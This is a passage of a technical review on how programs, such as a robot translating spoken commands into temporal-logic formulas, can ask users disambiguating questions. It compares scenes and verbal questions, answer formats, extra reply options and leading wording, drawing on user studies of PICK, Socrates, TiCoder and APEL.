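A scenario can also separate the candidates and still mean little to the user. Prasad and colleagues give the example of the date 10-10-2012, which might distinguish two regexes but, unlike 22-04-2012, doesn't show whether the day or the month comes first. PICK therefore also asks the language model to suggest scenarios, and users can edit the ones they see. Similarly, t1 includes the detail that the robot drives past the badge so that the user knows the robot could have taken it.

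The method needs small scenarios that make sense by themselves. The team left out database queries because judging a query's result often means looking through the underlying tables. Traces of two or three states were enough to separate LTL candidates like those in their study, but a robot's route of 20 moments would be harder to judge.

### What people got right with PICK

Prasad and colleagues tested PICK with people who had some programming experience, recruited on the crowdsourcing site Prolific. In the regex and access-control studies, a control group chose one candidate from a list or answered that none was right. Two other groups judged scenarios in PICK, one with the list of candidates visible and one without it. Each group had 50 people. The table shows the percentage who reached the right outcome.

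| Study | Problem | List only | PICK, list shown | PICK, list hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regexes | Words of a's and b's with b in every even position | 22 | 60 | 72 |
| Regexes | Valid 24-hour times | 62 | 66 | 84 |
| Regexes | Valid dates (no candidate is right) | 26 | 70 | 66 |
| Regexes | Variable names | 50 | 58 | 58 |
| Access control | Accounting documents | 40 | 66 | 70 |
| Access control | Student grades | 46 | 68 | 66 |
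| Access control | Servers and firewalls | 46 | 60 | 64 |

PICK's users did better than the control group in all 14 comparisons, and the difference was statistically significant in eight. On the first problem, 19 of the 50 control participants chose a pattern that accepts only words of even length. A single example, the word "aba", exposes the mistake. Thirteen members of the regex control group said they used regexes regularly, but none of them got both the first problem and the dates right.

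Hiding the list made no significant difference on any problem, although most participants in the regex study thought seeing it was or would be useful. This is encouraging for robot commands, because most users couldn't read the formulas anyway.

The result for dates is less impressive than it looks, because some participants may have succeeded by accident. No candidate was right, so they succeeded by eliminating them all, but mistaken or inconsistent answers can also eliminate every candidate. In the access-control study, where a right policy was always available, PICK's users ended up with no policy two to four times as often as the control group. Still, a user who ends up with no policy knows something has gone wrong, while someone who picks a slightly wrong one from a list may not find out for a long time.

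The LTL study had no control group of its own. The team took three sentences about a panel of red, green and blue lights from the two surveys by Greenman and colleagues. For each sentence, they used candidate formulas that the surveys' LTL-trained respondents had written, including a correct one. Fifty crowdworkers, who did not need to know LTL, judged traces without seeing the formulas.

They reached the right formula in 84 of 150 cases (56.0%). The trained respondents had written a correct formula in 104 of 240 cases (43.3%) in the first survey and 59 of 134 (44.0%) in the second.

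These figures don't show that PICK's users understood the sentences better than trained people did. The trained groups had to write a formula from nothing, which can go wrong in many ways. PICK's users only judged traces, while the program narrowed down a list of three to nine formulas that always contained the right one. With three candidates, a random pick would be right a third of the time. Judging one trace is also a smaller task than writing a formula, and Saha and colleagues give this as their reason for having language models judge traces. The crowdworkers' advantage came mainly from one sentence, which required the red light to be on in exactly one state. On the other two, they didn't differ significantly from either trained group. A fairer test would give LTL-trained people the same list of formulas or have them judge the same traces.

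Even with this easier task, 66 of the 150 outcomes, or 44%, were wrong. That count includes anyone who eliminated every candidate, so it isn't the share of people who would have accepted a wrong formula. The work was also longer than the number of candidates suggests:

| Sentence | Candidates | Median judgements by people who succeeded | Most that reliable answers would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red is on in exactly one state | 9 | 14 | 8 |
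| Red is on for a while or not at all, then off for good | 7 | 16 | 6 |
| Whenever red is on, blue is on then or later | 3 | 8 | 2 |

The last column assumes that every answer removes at least one candidate. PICK needs more answers because it drops a candidate only after repeated evidence.

### How well people judge a robot's route

Danas and colleagues tested a robot's routes through a building, which are more complex than coloured lights. They gave 100 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk 38 tasks each. In each task, the worker saw a command and a route and decided whether the route satisfied the command. The commands were ones that workers in an earlier study had struggled to write when they saw only example routes.

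The scores formed two groups. Only one worker scored between 68% and 74%, while 36% scored below that range and the rest above it. Danas and colleagues excluded the lower group as insincere, because earlier research had estimated that about 40% of Mechanical Turk workers don't make a genuine effort. They concluded that a genuine user would judge a route correctly 75–100% of the time.

Some of the lower group may well have been guessing. A person who guesses on 38 yes/no questions scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points, and has only about a 2% chance of reaching 68%. So 36 guessers would leave the middle of the range almost empty, as it was here. But people who tried hard and misunderstood the task could leave the same gap. One wrong idea about the instructions, or about a word such as "avoid", can make many of the 38 judgements wrong. The 40% estimate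 doesn't distinguish these people from guessers, because it is a rate for a whole population.

The exclusion is also circular, because it removes people for having low scores and then treats the others' high scores as evidence of what users can do. A sound exclusion would rely on something other than the answers under test, such as mistakes on a few very easy routes or implausibly fast responses, and Danas and colleagues report neither. If the lower group averaged 50% and the upper group 88%, for example, the average for everyone would be about 74%. A developer who can't tell which group a new user belongs to should plan for accuracy closer to the overall average than to the upper group's. Users may do better with their own commands, since the workers were judging other people's and many commented that they would have phrased them differently.

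The team estimates that questions could raise a robot's share of correct formulas from about 80% to 94–99%, but this depends heavily on user accuracy. The 94% figure is consistent with users fixing three quarters of the recoverable errors and never replacing a correct formula with a wrong one. However, the robot doesn't know which commands it has misunderstood, so it would also ask about the ones it got right. If every dialogue ended with the right choice 75% of the time, overall accuracy would be about 74%, lower than the 80% or so it gets without asking. The workers also judged one route at a time, while users of the proposed robot would choose among routes for up to ten formulas.

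### Words or scenes

The scene for t1 shows one run on one map, while the matching verbal question, "Must the robot get the badge even if it never goes to the lab?", covers every run without a lab visit. If the intended formula is among the candidates, this difference doesn't matter, because either kind of answer eliminates the same formulas. It matters when no candidate is right. Suppose the speaker wants the robot to fetch the badge only while someone is at the front desk. The speaker may reply "it depends" to the verbal question, but their answer to the scene may only reflect whether the picture happens to include a receptionist.

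A scene also includes incidental details, so a user may reject t1 because the robot is blocking the corridor. A verbal question avoids that problem but works only if the user's understanding of its words, including those for atomic propositions, matches their definitions in the program. For example, the user's meaning of "in the lab" can differ from the program's definition on whether the doorway counts, and a picture of the robot in the doorway would reveal the difference. *Show or Tell?* (2020) reaches a related conclusion about teaching, that demonstration is more robust than explanation when teacher and learner perceive things differently.

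No study seems to have asked people about the same pair of temporal formulas both by showing behaviours and by describing them. Siu and colleagues compared formats that all presented the formula itself, not a behaviour that would distinguish two formulas. The closest comparisons come from other fields, and their results don't all favour the same form.

*User Interaction Models for Disambiguation in Programming by Example* (Mayer, Soares and colleagues, 2015) reports a program synthesis study in which 29 people extracted data from text files. The participants highlighted a few examples, and the software generated a program to extract the rest. One version of the interface displayed an English description of this program, with alternatives for each part. Another displayed questions about specific pieces of output, such as whether to extract "D. Richards" or "C. D. Richards". Each participant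 did one task with each version and one with a basic interface that had neither feature.

| | Program described in English | Questions about specific output |
|---|---|---|
| Errors compared with the basic interface | fewer (p = 0.06) | fewer (p = 0.01) |
| Usefulness, from 1 to 7 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| Participants who used the feature when they had it | 45% | 93% |

The two versions did not differ significantly in the number of errors, and neither changed how long the tasks took. People clearly preferred the specific questions, but this may have been because they liked being asked. The English version left them to find the mistake and choose a correction themselves. Its descriptions were also clumsy. One was an instruction to extract everything between the first whitespace and the first dot after a word in "CamelCase". A short verbal question about one difference might have worked better.

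*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared the two forms more directly. GPT-4 questioned people for five minutes about which articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings look like valid email addresses. Depending on the group, it asked them to judge specific cases, answer general yes/no questions or answer open questions. GPT-4 then predicted their judgements on new cases. The experiment had 388 participants, including those in groups that used other methods.

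All three kinds of question improved the predictions for articles and bread. For email addresses, where people's preferences are most like a formal specification, only asking about specific cases improved the predictions significantly over asking nothing. This is weak evidence that cases work better than general questions, because each email group had only about 20 people and the researchers don't report a significant difference between the groups. In one example of how a general rule can mislead, a participant asked to describe valid addresses wrote that they should end in ".com" or "co.uk", but later accepted one that ended in ".edu". A user who answers a verbal question about a robot can make the same mistake by agreeing to a rule without thinking of the cases it excludes.

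One result from reward learning, in which a robot works out what a person values from their feedback, points the other way. In *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* (2024), participants gave 20 rounds of feedback on a robot's movements, either by choosing between two movements or by describing in words how one should change. The language version scored better on every attribute in the survey. But participants giving language feedback supplied the words themselves, so they didn't have to interpret a question, and they watched one movement per round instead of two. The result supports letting people explain what they see, which a program can do while also showing them a scene.

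### Combining the two

In *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (Basu, Singhal and Dragan, 2018), participants watched two ways of driving a simulated car, chose the one they preferred, and then named the feature most responsible for their choice, such as speed or distance from other cars. They preferred the driving that the system learned from both answers to the driving it learned from choices alone, and found the training a better experience.

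The choices themselves also became more reliable in a small pilot. Basu and colleagues assume that a person picks the better of two options, whose values differ by d, with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−βd)),

where a higher β means fewer mistakes. They estimated β at 1.6 for choices alone and 5.65 for choices with the added question. For d = 0.5, that is the difference between picking the better option 69% and 94% of the time. Having to give a reason may make people look more carefully, and the participants thought it helped them. However, the system chose different pairs for the two methods. When it was going to ask for a reason, it favoured pairs that differed in only a few features, and those may simply have been easier to compare.

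For the lab command, a program could show t1 and t2 side by side and ask whether the user accepts each one. If the user accepts only one, the program could ask what made the difference. If the user mentions the badge, the program has interpreted the choice correctly. If the user mentions the blocked corridor, the program shouldn't count the choice against any formula.

A simpler combination is a scene with a caption that states the difference. The program already has the trace for the scene and the extra condition χ for the caption. For t1, the caption could read "The robot stays out of the lab and never takes the badge." The caption states the absence, which a picture can't show, and the picture shows which badge and lab are meant. PICK has a similar optional mode that highlights where two scenarios differ, without words. Captioned scenes for temporal formulas still need to be tested with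 users.

Words and behaviours can also settle different parts of a formula. *Interactive Learning from Natural Language and Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic* (2022) describes DialogueSTL, which starts from a user's command and demonstrations and asks in words for any missing numbers. For a command about not running into walls, it asks how many seconds the constraint should last. The answer, 1,000 seconds, goes into the formula G[0,1000] ¬robotAtWall. A demonstration would convey that number poorly, because a run without a collision also fits any shorter limit. When a task has alternative goals, the user can demonstrate each one. In the reported tests, a rule-based program that always answered correctly could stand in for the user, so the tests don't show how well people handle the combination of questions and demonstrations.

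Finally, a verbal answer can guide which behaviours the program shows next. The learner in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* can prompt the user to name the kind of error in its current formula, such as a missing event or a wrong order, or to state the requirement itself. In one example with a delivery robot, the simulated user answers that an object should be delivered after a pickup. The learner turns this into G(pickup → F deliver) and first searches the formulas that fit it. It finds the right formula after 16 labelled traces, compared with 20 without the hint.

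In the experiments, all with simulated users, correct hints reduced the number of traces to label by up to 16%. Incorrect hints never kept the learner from finding the right formula as long as it used them only to rank candidates. A program whose users might misread a question can follow the same rule by using verbal answers to choose the next scene and eliminating candidates only after the user has judged a behaviour.

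## Choosing the answer format: yes/no, multiple choice or open

Once the program has expressed a difference in words or as a scene, it must choose what kind of reply the user can give. The answer format determines how much the program must compute in advance and which candidates a reply can rule out.

| Format | What the program computes | What an answer rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject one behaviour | One distinguishing trace | "Yes" rules out the candidates that reject the trace, "no" those that accept it |
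| Choose between two behaviours | Two traces on which the candidates differ | Only the candidates that accept the other behaviour and reject the chosen one |
| Choose among several meanings or outcomes | Groups that cover all the candidates without overlapping, and a description of each group | Every candidate outside the chosen group |
| Free text | A question beforehand, and an interpretation of the reply afterwards | Whatever contradicts the reply, if the program has understood it |

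A forced choice between two behaviours can be arbitrary, but adding the options "both" and "neither" fixes this. For t1 (no badge, no lab visit) and t2 (badge, no lab visit), the answer "both" leaves candidates B and D, "neither" leaves C, and "only t2" leaves A. "Only t1" fits no candidate.

The same problem affects a menu of planned routes. Fushimi and colleagues suggest showing the user a route for each candidate and letting them select the specification they want. But a route for A in which the robot fetches the badge and stays outside also satisfies B and D, so a user who likes it may want B or D rather than A. The program should check every displayed route against every candidate before inferring anything from the user's choice.

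For the lab command, a choice among meanings could start from what all four candidates share, that the robot must not enter the lab before it has had the badge, and ask what else the user wants:

- Nothing else. (B)
- It must get the badge, but it doesn't have to go into the lab. (A)
- It must get the badge and go into the lab. (C)
- It doesn't have to get the badge, but it must be holding it whenever it is in the lab. (D)

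### One four-way answer or two yes/no answers

If the user never makes a mistake, this question settles the matter at once, while yes/no questions about behaviours need two rounds. Mistakes complicate the comparison. Let e be the answer error rate and h(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e), the uncertainty about whether an answer is wrong. A balanced yes/no answer then carries

1 − h(e) bits,

and a four-way answer carries

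2 − h(e) − e log₂ 3 bits.

The last term is there because a wrong four-way answer could have come from any of three other meanings.

| Error rate | One yes/no answer | Two yes/no answers | One four-way answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 5% | 0.71 | 1.43 | 1.63 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.06 | 1.37 |
| 15% | 0.39 | 0.78 | 1.15 |
| 20% | 0.28 | 0.56 | 0.96 |

At equal error rates, the answer to one four-way question gives more information than the answers to two yes/no questions. But a four-way question takes more reading, so people may get it wrong more often. If they get yes/no questions wrong 10% of the time, the four-way question gives more information until its own error rate passes about 17%.

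These figures assume that the four candidates are equally likely, that one of them is the intended formula, that each yes/no question splits them evenly, and that errors are independent and equally common whatever the user meant. They also assume that errors in four-way answers are spread evenly across the three wrong options, which is the least favourable pattern. If users confused each option with only one other, such as A with B, a four-way answer with 10% errors would give 1.53 bits. In the lab example, the chance that the first answer is wrong makes the second yes/no question slightly unbalanced, but this reduces the information gained by less than 0.01 bits.

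The error rate of the four-way question depends on why people make mistakes. If a fifth of users don't understand the question and guess, they get half of the yes/no answers wrong, which gives the 10% error rate, and three quarters of the four-way answers wrong, which gives 15%. The four-way answer still carries slightly more information, 1.15 bits compared with 1.06 for two yes/no answers. If people also misread long options that they would have understood separately, this advantage could disappear.

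If the program stops asking questions after these answers, it should be judged by how often it picks the right formula, which bits measure only indirectly. Two yes/no answers, each with a 10% error rate, are both right 81% of the time, so by this standard the four-way question is better as long as its error rate is below 19%.

### How Socrates builds its options

Writing four options by hand is easy for four formulas, but a system may have to choose among hundreds of candidates. Socrates, Barnaby and colleagues' program synthesis system, constructs the options automatically. Its candidates are programs that fit a few examples from the user.

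Suppose three candidate programs each add a column to a table, containing the sum of its first two columns. One keeps every row, another first removes the rows with a negative number in column 1, and another first removes the rows with a zero there. Socrates then works as follows:

1. For each pair of programs, it computes the conditions on the input under which their outputs must differ.
2. A solver combines these into one precondition, a short description of a set of inputs on which as many pairs as possible disagree. Each basic condition in the description costs a penalty. Here the precondition is that the table has two rows, with −1 and 0 in column 1.
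3. Socrates works out what each program would do with such an input and groups the programs that would do the same.
4. It merges the groups into a few options of roughly equal size, usually three or four at most.
5. For each option, it finds the shortest description that fits all the programs in that group and none of the others. "The table has 2 rows" is enough for the program that keeps everything. The other two options need to say that one row remains and which value it contains.
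6. GPT-4o turns the precondition and the descriptions into an English question.

The user's choice eliminates every program outside the chosen group. Socrates repeats the process until the remaining programs are equivalent. Each program must fall under exactly one option so that the user's choice determines whether to keep it.

When the researchers assigned programs to options at random, Socrates needed 84% more questions, and the descriptions of the options became more than 2.5 times as complex. When it used any precondition that separated two programs instead of searching for a good one, its questions were simpler, but it needed twice as many.

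Barnaby and colleagues tested Socrates on 157 tasks in which a simulated user always answered correctly and the candidates always included the intended program. Socrates found that program every time. Earlier methods found it in 76–78% of the tasks on tables and nested data (JSON) and 86% of the image tasks. They failed mostly because they compared programs on a fixed set of inputs and stopped when the outputs matched, although the programs could still differ on other inputs. Most of the failures therefore had little to do with the answer format.

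In a user study, eighteen computer science students answered questions from Socrates and from earlier methods, in which users write or mark the correct output for a given input. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Domain | Multiple choice | Supplying the output |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | 93.8 | 86.7 |
| JSON | 77.8 | 54.1 |
| Image editing | 88.2 | 57.9 |
| Image search | 92.3 | 57.8 |
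| Overall | 88.5 | 64.1 |

Multiple choice took 48 seconds per question on average and supplying the output took 56, but the difference was significant only for tables. Multiple choice was also much more accurate, though it was compared with a laborious task. Barnaby and colleagues describe participants who miscounted entries while filling in a table, and a photo in which the object detector had missed two bicycles, so nobody could select them. The study therefore shows that choosing an answer is easier than supplying one, but not that four options work better than two.

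Even 88.5% accuracy is low for a system that eliminates programs after a single answer. Socrates needed four to six questions on average, depending on the domain. If errors are independent, a user answers four questions correctly only 61% of the time. A wrongly completed table also often shows what the user misunderstood, which a wrong choice does not.

### The same construction for temporal formulas

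A program can produce many different outputs from one input, but a temporal formula only accepts or rejects a trace. To get several outcomes from one question, the tool asking the questions can describe an incomplete situation and ask what the user would still require in it. The following example uses the lab formulas to illustrate this approach, which is untested.

Suppose the situation is that the robot never enters the lab, written G ¬lab. The program combines each candidate formula with this condition and groups the candidates that give equivalent results.

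| Candidate | Combined with G ¬lab | Meaning in this situation |
|---|---|---|
| A | G ¬lab ∧ F badge | Acceptable only if the robot gets the badge |
| B | G ¬lab | Acceptable with or without the badge |
| C | false | Never acceptable |
| D | G ¬lab | Acceptable with or without the badge |

The question becomes "Suppose the robot never goes into the lab. Is that all right?" The options are "Yes, with or without the badge", "Only if it gets the badge" and "No, it has to go into the lab". These options separate five of the six pairs of formulas. If the formulas are equally likely, the answer provides 1.5 bits of information. Only a user who chooses the first option needs another question, about the robot that puts down its badge. Users therefore answer 1.5 questions on average, compared with 2 in the yes/no series that starts with t1.

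The program could try many situations and score each one as Socrates scores preconditions. For the complexity penalty, it could use formula size and temporal depth, the two measures in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*. Temporal depth is the largest number of nested temporal operators in a formula. For example, G(p → F ¬q) has size 5 and depth 2.

The three-way question is better than a yes/no question about t1 only on average. Socrates ranks questions by their worst answer, so it would rank these two equally. The largest group in the three-way question contains two of the four formulas, so either question is guaranteed to remove only half of them.

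This question can also be asked visually, by showing the user t1 and t2 together and asking which are acceptable. The answer sorts the candidates into the same three groups.

### Judging a result or supplying it

A program can show the user a result and ask whether it is right, yes or no, or it can leave the result blank for the user to fill in. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues compared the two formats in TiCoder, a system for writing Python functions (*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*). A language model proposes several versions of a function and several tests. TiCoder runs every test on every version and asks the user about the test that comes closest to splitting the versions in half. For a function that should recognise two lowercase words joined by an underscore, it might ask whether "aa_bb_cc" should give "true". A "no" removes every version that accepts the string.

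Fifteen programmers each did three tasks, one with each version of the assistant. Each task had five suggested functions, four of them with bugs, and the programmers had to pick the correct one or say that none was right. The control version showed all five. The other two first asked about two tests and removed the functions that contradicted the answers.

| | No questions | Accept or reject a test result | Supply the result |
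|---|---|---|---|
| Mean correctness | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Mental workload (0–100) | 45.5 | 28.0 | 29.5 |
| Time in seconds | 328 | 284 | 254 |

The only significant improvement in correctness was from 0.40 to 0.84. Both kinds of question significantly reduced mental workload, but the differences in time were not significant.

One test shows why supplying a result can be harder. The function had to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that was missing from the sorted list 1, 2, 4, 6. Everyone who saw the result 0 correctly accepted it. Of those who had to supply the result, half wrote 0 and half wrote 3. Perhaps some people would also have accepted 3 if they had seen it, but the study didn't test this. In another task, however, both displayed results were wrong and everyone rejected them, so participants didn't simply approve whatever they saw.

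With simulated users who never make mistakes, supplying the result worked better than answering yes or no. For GPT-4-32k on MBPP, a set of short Python problems, the first-ranked function was right 67% of the time with no question, 82% after one yes/no answer and 85% after one supplied result. The order was the same for all seven models on both benchmarks. A supplied result gives the program more information, but the human participants were more successful with yes/no questions.

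For temporal formulas, the equivalent of supplying the result would be continuing a half-finished run. The user's continuation could reveal a behaviour that no candidate predicts. But users tend to show what they would normally do and leave out other behaviour they would allow, so someone who meant B would probably make the robot fetch the badge.

### How many options people can handle

Mayer and colleagues used questions with three options in their study of data extraction. Their software compares its preferred program with up to ten alternatives and finds the first place where the outputs differ. One program may highlight a piece of text that the other ignores, or the two may highlight overlapping pieces. The researchers merged these cases into one question: should the software highlight this piece, that piece or nothing? No participant needed more than five rounds for a field.

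Participants felt more confident in the results with these questions than without them, though the evidence is weak (p = 0.07). The ratings exclude more than 50 people who dropped out of the study, some of whom may have found the tool confusing.

Zhong, Snell and colleagues (2022), in *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, tested longer lists of options with people more like the users of a household robot. Their system, APEL, finds the right database query for a question in English. The language model Codex proposes queries, and APEL merges those that behave alike and keeps the 16 most frequent. It then searches for a small database on which the remaining queries return different results. The user sees the English question, the database and up to six results in random order, along with a "none of the above" option.

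To make the databases readable, the designers limited them to 30 records, or 15 where possible. They copied values from real data because people were confused by random values and impossible facts, such as the United States being in Asia. The databases in the study had eight records on average.

Eleven university students with no computer science degree and no experience with the query language SQL worked through 240 questions. Between two and three people saw each question, and each person judged about two databases per question. The students chose the right option 72% of the time. The right query was among the candidates for 88% of the questions. APEL's final query was right 75% of the time, as often as the database experts' original annotations and well above the 59% for Codex alone.

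The final accuracy could exceed the accuracy of individual answers because APEL lowers a query's probability after a contradiction instead of eliminating the query, combines answers from several people, and uses Codex's initial ranking. A robot usually has only one user to ask, so it can't average answers across people.

People answering about their own commands may be right more than 72% of the time, because the students had to interpret other people's sentences, some of which were vague. One sentence was about the number of friends Kyle has, and a database contained two students called Kyle. Others required adding six-digit numbers. Even at 72% accuracy, a choice among six equally likely options carries 1.08 bits if errors are spread evenly over the other five. That is about as much as two yes/no answers that are each wrong 10% of the time.

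None of these studies varied the number of options while keeping everything else the same. Participants in Barnaby and colleagues' study were right more often than those in Zhong and colleagues' study, but they were programmers, chose among descriptions rather than database results, and had an example to work from. Zhong and colleagues suggest that more options may take more effort, but they did not measure effort. Three or four meanings is therefore a sensible convention rather than a measured limit, and the limit probably depends on how long and how similar the options are.

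### Free text

An open question can bring out a meaning that is missing from the program's candidate formulas. For example, a user who is asked when the robot may enter the lab might answer "after it has the badge, unless there's a fire", which no set of options built from A, B, C and D could express.

*Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) compares open questions with choices between two items as ways to learn a person's preferences. When a language model predicted the preferences, open answers worked far better than pairwise choices. But the paper also reports a larger benefit from OPEN, a system that keeps explicit probabilities for what the person wants, and OPEN could use only the pairwise answers. Open answers pose the same problem for a program with a list of candidate formulas, because it can't update the list until it has turned the reply into logic.

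That translation can go wrong just as the original one did, as ClarifySTL's lost answer about the 30 seconds shows.

Adding a text field to a question with fixed options makes the design safer. APEL had such a field, and although Zhong and colleagues didn't use the replies to update its probabilities, one reply revealed a faulty question. The question was which recording company was founded first, but the database listed only the founding years of orchestras. The right answer was that there wasn't enough information, which APEL didn't offer as an option.

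### What the extra options should mean

Any question with fixed options also needs replies for users whose answer isn't listed. The program must give each of these replies its own meaning, because each affects the candidate formulas differently.

| Reply | To one behaviour | To a choice among meanings |
|---|---|---|
| "None of these" | Doesn't apply | Rejects every listed meaning |
| "I'm not sure" | Rules out nothing | Rules out nothing |
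| "Either is fine" | With two behaviours, rules out every candidate that rejects one of them | Points to a formula that allows what either meaning allows |
| "It depends" | The scene leaves out something that matters | The candidates probably lack a condition |

"None of these" is ambiguous unless the options cover every candidate. In one of Barnaby and colleagues' examples, Alice wants to blur every face in her photos except her own. The question describes Alice and two other people, and the options leave unblurred either Alice alone or Alice and one of the others. One candidate program would leave unblurred only the person on the far left, who isn't Alice, so answering "none of these" would support that program rather than show that all the candidates are wrong. If the options do cover every candidate, the same answer is evidence that the intended formula is missing, and the system asking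 the questions needs to respond differently.

The wording matters too. In Mayer and colleagues' interface, "nothing" was a definite answer meaning that the software should highlight neither piece of text. The crosses that marked such choices confused some participants at first.

Yes/no questions about behaviours have no "none of these" option, so they can fail to reveal that the user's intended formula is missing from the list. Suppose the user means A ∧ D, which requires the robot to get the badge and to be holding it whenever it is in the lab. The user rejects t1 and accepts t2, and the program settles on A. Both answers are correct and consistent, but the robot may now enter the lab without its badge. The four-way question gives this user a chance to object by choosing "none of these".

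Offering an "I'm not sure" option keeps guesses from counting as evidence. If a fifth of users would guess, a balanced yes/no answer carries 0.53 bits. If they all choose "I'm not sure" instead and everyone else is right, it carries 0.8 bits. Under the same assumptions, a four-way answer goes from 1.15 to 1.6 bits. Two yes/no answers with this option also carry 1.6 bits, so the four-way format's remaining advantage is that it takes one question instead of two. Siu and colleagues found that people don't always know when they are wrong, so the real benefit of the option will be smaller.

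TiCoder's third reply, "undefined", also removes nothing. It is for tests where the function has no proper result, such as the square root of a negative number. Fakhoury and colleagues consider it imperative that users can skip a test, because a single wrong answer removes every correct function from the list. Zhong and colleagues suggest asking for confidence ratings, since some participants spent too long trying to interpret vague questions.

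"Either is fine" can be highly informative, though it is easy to mistake for uncertainty. If the question is about t1 and t2, the answer means that the user accepts both, which leaves only B and D. The answer is less clear if the question is about two meanings. If the user doesn't mind whether the robot must fetch the badge (A) or needn't (B), B is the right choice because it allows both. If the choice is between A and D, the formula that allows everything allowed by at least one of them is A ∨ D, which is equivalent to B. This formula would let the robot put down its badge and walk in, so the program should show the user this behaviour before accepting the answer.

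If the user answers "It depends," the program should ask an open question, "What does it depend on?" If the existing atomic propositions can express what the user names, such as whether the robot is still holding the badge, the program can look for a candidate that makes the distinction. If the user mentions a receptionist and the program has no proposition for one, it has to add the proposition and translate the command again.

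## Keeping the question from misleading the user

Even when every user can find a suitable answer, the wording or layout of a question may push people towards one that doesn't match what they meant. Such a question is called leading. *SparkMe* (2026), which presents an AI system that interviews professionals about how they use AI at work, includes a prompt for judging the interviewer's questions. Under that prompt, a question is leading if it introduces new content, takes something for granted or evaluates what the interviewee has said.

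A program that asks about formulas has to introduce content the user didn't mention. Someone who says "Don't enter the lab until you have the badge" has probably not thought about a robot that never fetches the badge, so the program has to bring it up. The new content is a problem only if it favours one candidate.

| Fault | Misleading version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Names only one reading | You want it to visit the lab, right? | Once it has the badge, must the robot go into the lab, or may it stay outside? |
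| Takes something for granted | How long may the robot take to fetch the badge? | If the robot never goes into the lab, must it still fetch the badge, or may it leave it at the desk? |
| Offers two readings when others are possible | Should the robot just stay out, or get the badge and go in? | The same question with A, D and "none of these" as further answers |
| Favours an option by its position | "Get the badge and go in" comes first and is already ticked | The order is random and nothing is ticked |
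| Uses a word in its technical sense | Must the robot always be outside the lab or holding the badge? | Whenever the robot is in the lab, must it be holding the badge? |
| Shows scenes that differ in two respects | t1 next to a run in which the robot gets the badge and goes in | t1 next to t2 |
| Mixes up what is allowed and what is wanted | Is this what you would like? | Did the robot do everything you asked? |

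### Questions that name one side

People tend to agree with whatever a question puts to them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. A 1982 review of survey experiments by Kalton and Schuman describes a test by Schuman and Presser. Some respondents were asked whether they agreed or disagreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime, and others were asked about the opposite statement. 59.6% agreed with the first statement, but only 43.2% disagreed with the second. These shares would have been equal if wording made no difference. Across many experiments of this kind, the effect averages about ten percentage points, though it is smaller among carefully screened respondents.

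This should carry over only partly. Someone who has just given a command knows more about what they want than a survey respondent knows about the causes of crime. People can also resist a wrong suggestion when they can check it, as the programmers using TiCoder did. But the program asks about cases the user may never have considered, and the user then has to form a view on the spot, as the respondents did.

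Adding "or not" to a question has little effect on the answers. Kalton and Schuman report that experiments generally found only small differences between "Do you favour X?" and "Do you favour or oppose X?" Naming a specific alternative, as in "Do you favour X or Y?", often changed the answers a great deal, in some cases because the alternative brought in a new issue. A program can name a specific alternative without bringing in a new issue if the two sides of the question match the two sides of the logical difference, as in "Must it fetch the badge, or may it leave it at the desk?" for A and B.

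If the program does ask a yes/no question, it can choose which mistake a careless "yes" will cause. Take the earlier example in which D has a 4% chance of being the intended formula, missing it gives a loss of 100, and any other mistake gives a loss of 1. Suppose a tenth of users say "yes" to everything. If the program asks "May the robot go into the lab without the badge, once it has had it?", a tenth of the users who meant D will wrongly allow it, which adds 0.04 × 0.1 × 100 = 0.4 to the expected loss. If it asks "Must the robot be holding the badge whenever it is in the lab?", a tenth of the other users will get a needless restriction, which adds only about 0.1.

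A one-sided question may also affect what people think later. Clifford and Sullivan (2023), in *Do Survey Questions Spread Conspiracy Beliefs?*, surveyed the same people up to four times in about a week; 1,050 completed the last survey. Some questions asked whether people agreed with a conspiracy theory, and others asked them to choose between the theory and a conventional explanation. Among people who had seen an agree/disagree question once before, endorsement of the theory a week later was about three percentage points higher than the baseline of 21%. The two-sided question had no significant effect. The evidence that the two formats differ is mixed, because the difference was significant after one earlier exposure but not after three. An earlier exploratory study by the same researchers found no effect of exposure.

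For a robot command, the delay is seconds rather than a week, and the user can compare the suggestion with their own intention. Still, if a program asks "You want it to visit the lab, right?" and then several more questions, the first question could influence the later answers. Naming both sides from the start is an easy precaution.

### What the wording takes for granted

"How long may the robot take to fetch the badge?" has no good answer for someone who meant B. If they say "ten minutes", perhaps thinking of occasions when the robot needs to go into the lab, the program may treat fetching the badge as compulsory, even though the user never said it was.

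The best-known experiment on question wording is about memory. Simply Psychology's *Loftus and Palmer (1974)* describes how participants watched accidents and then estimated the cars' speed. Estimates averaged about 41 mph when the question said the cars "smashed" into each other and about 32 mph when it said "contacted". The result has often failed to replicate. In *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents*, Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024) showed a video of an accident to 1,204 people across two experiments. They found no overall difference in estimated speed between "smashed" and "hit" in the first experiment, or between "smashed" and "contacted" in the second.

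Asking users to describe what they want before showing them a question may not make them less influenced by its wording. In the first experiment, Holmes and colleagues had some participants write a description of the accident and others do an unrelated task, and this made no significant difference. People who had written longer descriptions were less influenced by the verb, but they may have been paying more attention.

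So there is little reason to worry that a single vivid verb will change what a user remembers wanting. The question about fetching the badge is still harmful, because the program treats any answer as agreement with something the question assumed. To prevent this, the program can list what must be true for the question to make sense and check that every remaining candidate guarantees it. "How long may the robot take to fetch the badge?" makes sense only if the robot must fetch it, which A and C guarantee but B and D don't.

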